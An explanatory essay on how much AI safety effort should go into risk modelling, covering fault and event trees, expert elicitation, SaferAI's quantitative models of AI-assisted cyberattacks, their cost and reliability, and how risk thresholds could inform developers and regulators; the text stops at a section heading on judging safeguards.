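# How much AI safety effort should go into risk modelling

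## What risk modelling is and why its share of effort is disputed

Risk modelling means setting out, step by step, how a hazard could cause harm, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. Engineers developed it for nuclear plants and spacecraft, and banks and insurers have their own versions. In the past decade researchers have tried to apply it to advanced AI systems, whose possible harms include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control over the systems. Its share of the limited budget for AI safety is disputed because it competes for people and money with other work, such as testing what AI systems can do, building safeguards against misuse, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

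### From hazard to harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building traces the causal steps from a hazard (the source of the risk) to a harm (the resulting damage). Risk estimation then assigns a likelihood and an amount of harm to the scenario.

A household that deep-fries its food can trace how a hazard leads to harm and estimate the expected loss with simple arithmetic. The hazard is a pan of hot oil, and the harm is a burnt-out kitchen, which happens only if the cook leaves the room, the oil catches fire and the smoke alarm fails. Suppose the family fries 100 times a year, the cook walks away 1 time in 100, unattended oil ignites 1 time in 50 and the alarm fails 1 time in 10. Multiplying these gives 0.002 burnt kitchens a year, or one every 500 years. If a new kitchen costs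 $40,000, the expected loss is $80 a year. The numbers are invented, but they can help the family decide whether to buy a second alarm. One that fails just as often would cut the expected loss to $8 a year, provided the two alarms fail independently. It would add nothing if both were wired to the same dead circuit.

Risk estimates don't have to be as definite as these figures, and can be expressed in bands or in words. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues use as an example, places threats ranging from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact bands.

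Analysts can map a scenario backwards or forwards. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works backwards to the combinations of failures, joined by AND and OR, that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initial event and branches forwards according to whether each safeguard holds or fails. For AI, an event tree might begin with the release of a model that writes convincing phishing messages, then branch on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences catch the attack and whether the attackers reach critical infrastructure. Its endings would range from minor disruption to a power failure. Probabilistic risk assessment, a form of risk modelling developed for nuclear plants, combines many such trees.

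Unlike the family, which can count how often its cook leaves the room, modellers of most AI scenarios have nothing to count. They turn instead to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. Typically, each expert gives an estimate in private, the group discusses its disagreements, and everyone then revises their estimates. This structure is meant to limit known faults of judgement such as overconfidence.

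A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It resembles a risk model, but its writer starts from the claim of safety and gathers support for it, whereas a risk modeller starts from the ways things could go wrong. A risk model can serve as evidence in a safety case. Touzet and colleagues warn against replacing the risk model with a safety case, because a persuasive case can leave whole routes to failure unexamined.

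### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

Most of what developers publish about the dangers of their systems comes from capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, such as solve a set of hacking exercises or answer questions about laboratory methods. The scores are relevant to risk, but nobody could work out from them alone how often harm will occur. Touzet and colleagues therefore class them as inputs to a risk model. The scores don't cover who would misuse the system, against which target or by what route, and they measure tasks solved, whereas a risk estimate needs the amount of harm and its likelihood.

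A formula that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025, in a framework for applying probabilistic risk assessment to AI, makes the gap visible:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

A capability evaluation mainly helps estimate the first factor. Suppose two AI systems pass the same test, so this factor is 1 for both. Only vetted laboratories can use one system, and its chance of misuse is 1 in 10,000. Anyone can download the other, and its chance of misuse is 1 in 100. If misuse leads to harm 1 time in 20 in both cases, the scenario has a probability of 1 in 200,000 for the restricted system and 1 in 2,000 for the open one, a hundredfold difference even though both passed the same test.

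Studies of uplift are closer to what a risk model needs. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task from using an AI system. If 8 novices in 100 finish a laboratory task with a search engine alone and 14 in 100 finish it with an AI assistant, the uplift is 6 percentage points. Uplift is still only one input, since the modeller also has to know how many people would try and how well they would do at the remaining steps. The comparison may also become harder to make outside the laboratory. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as AI becomes part of ordinary operations, which might leave recruited volunteers as the only source of a baseline.

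Turning a test score into a risk estimate requires further estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts use their judgement to estimate each quantity in the risk model at several levels of AI capability. For example, they estimate the chance that a given attacker completes a given step with an AI system that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) describes a more automated method for biological weapons. A statistical model predicts how likely each AI-written step of building the weapon is to succeed, and the method combines these predictions and weights them by expected casualties. Both methods start from a test score, but the risk estimate depends at least as much on what the modellers add afterwards. Jackson and colleagues think modellers rely heavily on expert judgement partly to make up for evaluations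 that do not measure what risk models require.

### How the question of priority arose

Attempts to model AI catastrophes are older than the current AI systems. In 2017, Barrett and Baum drew fault trees for a catastrophe from superintelligent AI, without putting numbers on them. In July 2021, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) introduced a series of eight posts about a broader project on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The project team extended a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that showed how the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk depend on one another. They also began turning it into software that could accept probability estimates.

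The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers how machines with high-level intelligence might be developed, how fast they might improve, how they could fail, and what difference various kinds of safety research might make. It gives two modest reasons for modelling: bringing scattered debates into one coherent picture should improve those debates, and a model that accepts numbers could help with exploration and planning. The first benefit does not depend on the numbers being right, because two people who disagree about the danger can still use the model to find the premise they disagree on. A later thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to automate what the team had done by hand.

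For a few years this interested mainly researchers, until the European Union's Code of Practice was published in 2025. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories commit to modelling the systemic risks of their systems. The Code uses "modelling" more narrowly than Touzet and colleagues do. Signatories develop risk scenarios under one measure, model the risk under another and estimate it under a third, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are.

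In November 2025 Jan and Charbel posted "A Call for Better Risk Modelling" on the forum LessWrong, asking more people in AI safety to work on risk modelling. They argued that few people were doing it and that outsiders who improved the methods could influence what companies do under the Code. Anyone who took it up would have less time for their current work.

The post also lists objections. Companies may already have good models that they keep private, and published scenarios could give attackers ideas. These objections affect who should do the modelling and how much of it to publish. Two others are more fundamental because they concern whether anyone can do it well. There are no failure data for catastrophes that have never happened, and estimates from domain experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) have differed by a factor of about 100. On the lack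 of data, Jan and Charbel reply that AI progress will probably be continuous, so researchers can keep measuring key capabilities and feeding the results into the models. This supplies the models' inputs but leaves the rest of the chain untested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which applies a method from cyber risk to biological risk, acknowledges that deliberate biological attacks are too few and too varied to check such a model against, and that its probabilities remain structured expert opinion.

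### How small the field is

Jan and Charbel supported their claim of neglect with two counts. A literature review, done partly with the AI system Claude, turned up fewer than ten papers that modelled catastrophic risk from frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. They also searched Google Scholar:

| Search term | Results |
|---|---|
| "AI Risk Model", "Modelling" or "Modeling" | 123 |
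| "AI Interpretability" | 2,620 |
| "AI Evaluation" | 10,300 |

These figures amount to about 21 results for interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, and about 84 for evaluation for every result on risk modelling. Large gaps would remain even if the search had considerable errors, so the counts are fair evidence that few researchers were publishing under that name.

They are weaker evidence about the amount of work, because the field's terminology is unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that people in the field sometimes call the mapping of consequences "threat modelling", a term that means something else in cybersecurity. The search could miss work under that heading, or under "safety case" or "probabilistic risk assessment". Other results may be irrelevant, because in medicine and banking an "AI risk model" is often a tool that predicts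 the risk of a patient or a borrower, and "AI evaluation" covers tests of every sort of product. Models that companies keep private do not appear on Google Scholar. The count of fewer than ten papers is more relevant, but it depends on a judgement about what qualifies, and the post does not give its criteria. None of these figures measures money or working hours.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the searches, so growth since then has to be judged from the work that has appeared. Modelling of cyber risk has advanced furthest. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes these models and SaferAI's plans to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons next, and loss of control later. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, SaferAI now leads the risk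 modelling on those weapons for a consortium under the research organisation FAR.AI.

Work on loss of control has so far focused on scenarios. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) draw on a school of safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control, not only as the result of broken parts. An analyst in this tradition might ask how an AI system could fail to respond as expected even when its developer has correct information about it and issues the correct command.

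Other work has started with the likelihoods. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts on 24 areas of AI risk. For 18 of the areas, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if present trends continue. The study's examples of catastrophic harm, more than a million deaths and losses above $100 billion, are very different events. A single probability for a whole area of risk also gives little guidance on where to intervene.

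Other authors still disagree about the form an answer should take. *Dark Speculation* (2025) combines narrative scenarios with mathematics from insurance, while *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends ways of handling uncertainty that do not rely on probabilities.

The field is therefore larger than it was in November 2025, but still small. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, call it nascent and say it rests on a small number of publications. Workshop participants worried that it lacked the resources to keep up with new risks. These people build risk models and would gain from more funding for them, but the overlap between author lists also suggests that the field is small. Papadatos and Murray of SaferAI co-wrote both the paper by Jackson and colleagues and the one by Touzet and colleagues, and Lohn also co-wrote the former.

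### What the next unit of effort achieves

A field doesn't necessarily deserve more effort just because it is small. The total value of risk modelling is everything it achieves compared with having none. Its marginal value is what one more month of work, or one more grant, would add. Someone dividing a budget needs to know the marginal value, which can be low even when the total is high. The family's rough model was worth making because it drew attention to the smoke alarm, but spending a month to establish that oil ignites 1 time in 47 rather than 1 in 50 would not change what the family does.

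The two can differ, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an organisation could assign up to four researchers to risk modelling for a year, and that one more researcher on evaluations would avert 3 units of expected harm.

| Researchers on risk modelling | Harm averted by the last one added | Total averted | Average per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 7 |
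| 3 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 3.9 |

The organisation should stop at two modellers, because the third and fourth people would each do more good in evaluations. A manager who looked only at averages would keep hiring, because the average is still above 3 with four modellers.

The argument from neglect depends on returns falling in this way and on risk modelling still being near the top of the table. That may be so, but a field can also be small because the problem is hard, in which case the first researcher may achieve little. Returns can even rise for a while, because a half-finished model with no estimate for the most important step may not change any decision until someone completes it. Extra funding may also achieve less than expected. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues said that estimates need people who understand both AI and the field in which the harm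 would occur, and that such people are rare. If a grant only draws them away from other safety work, it doesn't increase total safety effort.

The value of additional risk modelling depends on four things. The first is whether it improves decisions, since a risk model reduces harm only if someone who has seen it acts differently and better. The second is fragility, or how much the estimate moves when a doubtful assumption changes. The third is false precision, which differs from fragility because it lies in how people state or read an estimate. The same fragile estimate may do little damage as a wide range with its assumptions attached, but a great deal as a single number in a headline. SaferAI warns in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that nobody should base decisions directly on its current estimates without further validation. The fourth is how much risk the same person or money would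 remove in evaluations, safeguards or alignment research. The answer will differ between a biosecurity specialist, whose knowledge the models lack, and an engineer halfway through building a safeguard.

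## What a team gets for building one risk model

SaferAI published nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the models and their results, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the reasons for each step in building them. For each type of attack, the team got an estimate of yearly harm, a range around it and a breakdown of where AI helps the attacker. Human experts made the estimates for only one model, which SaferAI says cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. A language model simulating experts made the estimates for the other eight.

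### Choosing what to model

The method has six steps. The team chooses scenarios, splits each one into factors that someone can estimate, and works out the harm without AI. It then picks test scores that indicate what an AI system can do, asks experts how AI at each level would change the factors, and combines their answers.

A scenario is a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI's initial lists allow 560 combinations. The team favoured attacks that already happen, and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and attacks where it expected AI to add little. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the selection. The team graded attackers from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states), using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation.

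| Scenario | Attacker | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Amateur with up to $1,000 (OC1) | Diverts a company's invoice payment |
| Data breach | One to three people with about $10,000 (OC2) | Buys stolen logins, copies data and demands money |
| Access broker | One to three people with about $10,000 (OC2) | Tricks staff into installing malware and sells their logins |
| Denial of service | Professional crime group (OC3) | Floods a bank's or retailer's systems with traffic |
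| Ransomware, small firm | About ten people with $1m (OC3) | Steals and encrypts data, then demands a ransom |
| Ransomware, large firm | About ten people with $1m (OC3) | Does the same to a better-defended company |
| Sabotage, regional utility | Leading state-level institution (OC4) | Cuts power to tens of thousands of customers |
| Sabotage, major utility | Leading state-level institution (OC4) | Cuts power to about a million customers |
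| Espionage | Top unit of a leading state (OC5) | Steals weapons designs with malware that rewrites itself |

The nine scenarios can't show how AI changes cyber risk on average, because the team left out attacks where it expected AI to give attackers little help. The scenarios also exclude attacks that only AI would make possible, since those have no past cases to start from.

### The formula

Every model uses the same formula:

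expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

An example with invented figures shows how it works.

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Harm per success | $1m | $1m | 1 |
| Expected annual harm | $20m | $43.2m | 2.16 |

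AI more than doubles the harm here, although no single factor rises by more than half. The probability of success contributes most, but its contribution in dollars depends on the order in which the factors change. It adds $10m if it changes first, taking the harm from $20m to $30m, and $14.4m if it changes last, taking the harm from $28.8m to $43.2m. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by applying Shapley values, a rule for dividing credit, to logarithms. The harm grows by a factor of 2.16, and the logarithm of 2.16 is the sum of the logarithms of the four multipliers, whatever their order. On that basis, the probability of success accounts for 53% of the increase, and attackers and attempts share the rest equally.

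To calculate an attack's probability of success, the team breaks the attack into steps and multiplies together the estimated chance of success at each step, given success at the one before. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving between machines. The team includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. Where an attacker can try two routes through a step and needs only one to work, the model combines their probabilities. For example, if two independent routes work 30% and 20% of the time, there is a 44% chance that at least one works.

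A team has to decide how finely to split an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that narrow questions are easier for experts to answer and that the answers show which step AI helps with. But to split a step, the team must list the ways an attacker could complete it, and the list will miss some that an expert answering a broader question would have allowed for. Each extra factor also takes more work. SaferAI has not yet compared its totals with experts' direct estimates of the overall harm, so the case for splitting is mainly that it shows where AI contributes to the risk. SaferAI also models the four factors as independent, although more criminals would presumably join in if more attacks succeeded.

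### One baseline in full

The model of ransomware attacks on small firms shows how much judgement goes into the figures even before AI is considered. The attackers are gangs of about ten people who use ransomware supplied by larger criminal groups. They break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy the victim's data, encrypt the originals and demand payment. Their victims have 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10m to $50m.

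Nobody has counted such gangs, so the team estimated the number. It started with an assumed 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware groups, about 200 of them gangs of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine gangs, which the team rounded to ten. With other plausible fractions, its estimates ranged from 1 to 40.

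For attempts per gang the team settled on 200 a year, with a range of 75 to 500. The chance of success came from multiplying the steps. Getting in has a 60% chance, running malicious code 50%, gaining higher privileges 70%, moving through the network 65% and doing the final damage 80%. These five multiply to 11%, and the easier steps bring the figure down to 6.4%. Harm per success is about $815,000, made up of $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The team rounded this to $0.8m:

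10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8m = $102m a year

The team checked whether the result was plausible. It implies that each gang collects about $2.1m a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If all affiliates earned at that rate, ransoms worldwide would total about $600m a year, not far from a published estimate of $813m for 2024. This check would catch a very large error in the ransom figures, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated harm.

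Better data is hard to get because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks, so the team had a specialist review each baseline. In one test, the team gave a reviewer 12 probabilities, including three it had falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was paying attention, but an error shared by the whole field would be harder to catch.

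### From test scores to expert estimates

To add AI to a model, the team needed a measure of what AI systems can do. It looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system for marking. It kept Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

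The team linked each factor to one of the two benchmarks. In the small-firm ransomware model, BountyBench informs the estimates of how many attackers there are and how likely they are to get in, while Cybench informs the estimates of movement through the network and ransom size. Some of these links are weak. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark, and neither tests social engineering (tricking people), which phishing depends on.

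Turning a score into a level of ability also takes some improvisation. BountyBench has no reliable ranking by difficulty, so the team had a language model rank the tasks and asked an expert to check part of the ranking. The best system with detailed published results had solved five tasks, in positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The positions of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the fifteenth would take the total past 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks. This gives experts a single level to imagine, but the real system had failed most of those 14 and solved three harder ones.

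For the human estimates, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. Each estimate had a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, the expert's confidence that the truth lay in that range, and written reasons. After an online discussion led by superforecasters, the experts did a second round. Over the two rounds, that comes to about 900 estimates for one model.

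The discussion is useful in itself because it shows what the experts disagree about. On the number of attackers, some argued that barriers other than technical skill keep people out of the ransomware business. LockBit, once the largest ransomware group, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, which AI doesn't help anyone pay. Others thought newcomers could work without a group and reuse old ransomware code. On the number of attempts, some expected AI to save gangs much of the technical work, while others doubted that gangs would want to attack more often and risk attention. Someone who later found evidence on either point would know which factor to change.

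The experts' ranges deserve less confidence than their reasons. An expert should give a wider range when their best guess is further from everyone else's, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI ability. Another's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

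The team combined the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. The program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible totals. The simulation assumes that safeguards never stop attackers from making full use of the AI system. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could include the chance that an attacker gets this access as another factor. In the invented example above, if safeguards kept AI from three quarters of attackers, the added harm would fall from $23.2m to $5.8m.

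### What the models found

With the AI systems of late 2025, estimated harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing, where the simulated experts cited AI's help with personalising emails and researching victims. Neither benchmark tests those skills, so this result has little to do with the scores meant to inform it. The team also modelled an AI system able to solve every task in both benchmarks, and the estimates were higher still.

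Harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removes the unlikely but very high values that pull up an average. Their formula for the average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline runs from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, for an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert says that AI raises the most likely value to 11 but gives a range of 5 to 17, the average drops to 11. The modelled harm then falls by about half, even though the expert predicted an increase. Part of the fall in these scenarios may therefore come from how the simulated experts set their ranges.

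The published ranges for ransomware against small firms, also from simulated experts, are very wide:

| AI system available to attackers | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8m | $103m | $1.75bn |
| Solves every task in both benchmarks | $30m | $196m | $2.91bn |

For late-2025 AI, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. The $103m here is not directly comparable with the $102m baseline, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline comes from plain multiplication and the $103m from the simulation, and the two methods can give very different results from the same inputs. With late-2025 AI, the most likely values for the separate steps multiply to a success rate of about 11%, but the most likely success rate in the simulation is 1.6%. This is because many of the ranges include much lower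 values, and a low value at any one step reduces the whole product.

The main cause of the increase varied by scenario. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because the simulated experts expected more attacks to attract the police. Of the steps in an attack, AI tended to help most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though this too varied widely. In the model that human experts estimated, SaferAI attributes most of the early gain in success to obtaining higher privileges on the victim's system.

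The team included two pairs of scenarios to see whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger targets. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware. The results for electricity utilities were mixed. The number of attackers going after big utilities increased more than the number going after smaller ones, but successful attacks on big utilities increased less.

### How the simulated experts compared with people

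Simulated experts supplied the estimates of AI's effect in eight of the nine models, so the results depend heavily on the quality of those estimates. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different personas, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and asked each for estimates. Both groups made estimates for the small-firm ransomware model, so their answers can be compared.

The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies the quantities together. If one estimator's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half of another's, the total is an eighth as large. In the full model, the increase in harm estimated by the human experts could be more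 than ten times the simulated one.

Neither group's estimates have yet been tested against real incidents, so the humans may be the ones who are wrong. The comparison does show that estimates can depend more on who or what makes them than on which AI system is being assessed. The five simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five are the same language model. They also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system, although the instructions said that it could do everything the weaker one could.

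SaferAI warns about basing decisions on the estimates, but Murray and colleagues think the models can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. Comparing steps of the same attack seems safer than comparing scenarios, since consistently underestimating quantities would distort some scenarios more than others.

### What it costs to build and update a model

SaferAI's $10,000 and eight weeks cover the expert estimates for one model. That is about $11 for each of roughly 900 estimates and the reasons behind it, which is cheap for specialists who understand both AI and cybersecurity. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* puts the commitment at up to a month of part-time work per expert. Nine experts sharing $10,000 would get about $1,100 each, so another team might have to pay more, particularly if it couldn't find experts willing to take part out of interest.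 At the same rate, human estimates for all nine models would cost $90,000 and take nearly a year and a half if done one after another.

These sums leave out the staff who choose the scenarios, research the baselines, run the workshop and write the software. There seems to be no public figure for their time, or for the total hours that the experts worked. The cyber report has 20 authors, about half of them from SaferAI, but that doesn't show how long any of them spent on it, so anyone planning a budget has to make assumptions. If two people spent three months on a model at $120,000 a year each, including overheads, their time would cost $60,000 and the expert estimates would add a sixth to that. If they needed a year, their time would cost $240,000 and the expert estimates would add about 4%. Simulated experts would replace only the expert estimates, which are the smaller cost in both cases.

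Later models should take less work, because a team can reuse the method, the software and some of the baseline research. The team will save less work in a new field, where it needs different experts, data and tests.

How much work it takes to keep a risk model up to date depends on what has changed. The experts estimated each factor at several levels of AI ability, so when a new AI system comes out, the team can enter its benchmark scores and get a new estimate. Once AI systems solve every task in the benchmarks, though, even stronger systems will get the same estimate, and the team has to choose harder tests and go back to the experts. SaferAI says it is working on adding other evidence, including more realistic cyber exercises and records of incidents.

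The baseline also goes out of date. In one survey that the team used, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025. Updating a single figure like this takes little work, but accounting for a change in how criminals operate takes more. Some ransomware groups have already stopped encrypting data and now only threaten to publish it, so a model built around encryption would need different steps. Murray and colleagues expect that teams will have to keep revising such models and eventually replace them.

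### Two other designs

The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, whose three-part formula appeared earlier, requires less exact estimates. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the framework's users start from an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and systematically work out which hazards could follow. They place each scenario in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, which runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. The bands span orders of magnitude. A scenario that has a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 and would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people has an expected toll of between 0.1 and 10 deaths a year.

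Placing a scenario in a band takes less work than collecting 900 estimates, so a team can cover more scenarios. According to SaferAI's paper, the framework may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Its results are also less useful for deciding where in a scenario to intervene, because its formula has three parts, while SaferAI's models have a probability for every step. The framework seems better suited to a first survey of many risks, and SaferAI's method to studying a few closely.

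In his 2025 work on bioterrorism, some of it with John Halstead, Luca Righetti starts from the result of a single test. He supposes, for example, that AI increases by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and estimates how much this would raise the probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose one person a year with this kind of education wants to cause an epidemic. Suppose also that 2% of such people could make the virus without AI, 12% could with it, and 1 in 20 of those who could make it would start an epidemic. AI then raises the yearly probability of an epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000. If an epidemic would kill a million people, AI adds 5,000 expected deaths a year. If only one person every ten years wanted to cause an epidemic, AI would add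 500 a year.

A calculation like this needs only a few inputs, and a team can do it before the test, so everyone knows in advance what a given result would mean. But it covers only one route to one kind of harm. In biology, a team can also roughly check the baseline, because the absence of such attacks in recent years limits how high it can plausibly be.

### Loss of control

SaferAI designed its method to cover loss of control as well, but much of the method doesn't apply to that risk. There is no baseline, because people can't lose control of AI systems in a world without them. There are also no criminals whose numbers and attempts a team could estimate. SaferAI now says it is taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control.

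A 2025 method by Chin covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, an analyst using the method describes a risk along seven dimensions, including intent and reach, and then maps the steps from hazard to harm without attaching numbers.

A team that models loss of control today should therefore expect a description of how it could happen and a list of points where someone might prevent it, but not a figure for annual harm like the one for ransomware. SaferAI's $10,000 is also a poor guide to the cost, because it paid for the numerical estimates that a loss-of-control model would leave out.

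## Which decisions a risk model could change

Jan and Charbel call for more work on risk modelling and list five things it could help with. Each corresponds to a decision that particular people have to make.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they might do differently |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk to accept | Mostly developers today, regulators in other industries | Move the limit, or the test result that triggers new safeguards |
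| Whether safeguards are enough | A developer's leadership, then the EU's AI Office | Delay a release, restrict access or protect a different step |
| Which evaluations to build | Evaluation teams and their funders | Test a skill that matters to the harm and has no good test |
| Which disagreement to settle first | Research funders, and regulators with conflicting advice | Pay for evidence on the number that experts dispute |
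| Whether to act at all | Legislators and ministers | Pass, tighten or drop a rule |

One model is unlikely to serve all five decisions equally well. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model for checking whether an AI system has crossed a limit has to be clearest around that limit, while a model for choosing safeguards has to represent the causes of harm correctly. A team should therefore know which decision it wants a model to inform before building it.

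### Setting a limit on risk

Developers mostly use capability thresholds, promising to add safeguards or stop once an AI system reaches a certain level of ability. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for example by ruling out any system that would add more than a given amount to expected yearly losses.

A risk model can connect an AI system's abilities to the limit its developer sets on losses. Suppose a developer decides that its system may add at most $50m a year to losses from one type of cyberattack, and experts estimate the added losses at four levels of ability. All the figures are invented.

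| Test tasks solved, out of 40 | Estimated added loss per year | Added loss if the estimates are three times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5m | $15m |
| 20 | $20m | $60m |
| 30 | $60m | $180m |
| 40 | $150m | $450m |

On these estimates, a system that solves 20 tasks is within the limit and one that solves 30 exceeds it, so the developer could require new safeguards for any system that solves more than 20. If the estimates are three times too low, a system that solves 20 tasks is also over the limit, so a cautious developer would require the safeguards for any system that solves more than 10. Once the threshold is set, the release team only has to run the test and count the solved tasks.

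*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, but not yet to replace them. A limit on harm is better founded because harm is what people want to avoid, but harm is much harder to estimate accurately than capabilities are to test.

A later paper, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), goes further for some risks. It proposes that developers sort AI systems into tiers by the likelihood and severity of harm wherever the numbers are good enough, use scenarios where they aren't, and use capability tiers only where scenarios also fail. It describes cyber risk as a good candidate for numerical estimates because it has a known baseline, organisations already report many attacks, and small harms will probably appear before large ones. Schuett is a co-author, as are several people who build risk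 models at SaferAI.

Under the Code of Practice, published a month later, signatories must define their risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. Touzet and colleagues would give these estimates a larger role. In their proposal, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance before certifying an AI system for use.

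Jackson and colleagues caution that most current models cover only some of the ways harm could occur. Their estimates may therefore be lower bounds, but someone enforcing a limit needs an upper bound. In the example above, a modelled loss of $20m would not show that a system is within the $50m limit if the model leaves out half the ways criminals could use it.

Jackson has also proposed a method designed for thresholds. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that lead to it. The network can include the defenders' response and produce the probability that AI-assisted attacks exceed a set limit. But it requires many estimates. A factor with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Unless experts can supply these numbers reliably, Koessler and colleagues' position still looks right.

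A risk model can't settle how much harm is acceptable. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies commonly decide this in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and that the US nuclear regulator uses numerical limits. AI companies mostly decide this themselves, but legislators have begun to specify amounts of harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1bn in damage, and a test score can't be compared with either figure.

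A regulator can also add up estimates of harm from different companies to get a total, which it can't get from capability scores. If five companies each stay just within a limit of $50m a year, their combined estimated harm is almost $250m a year.

### Judging safeguards

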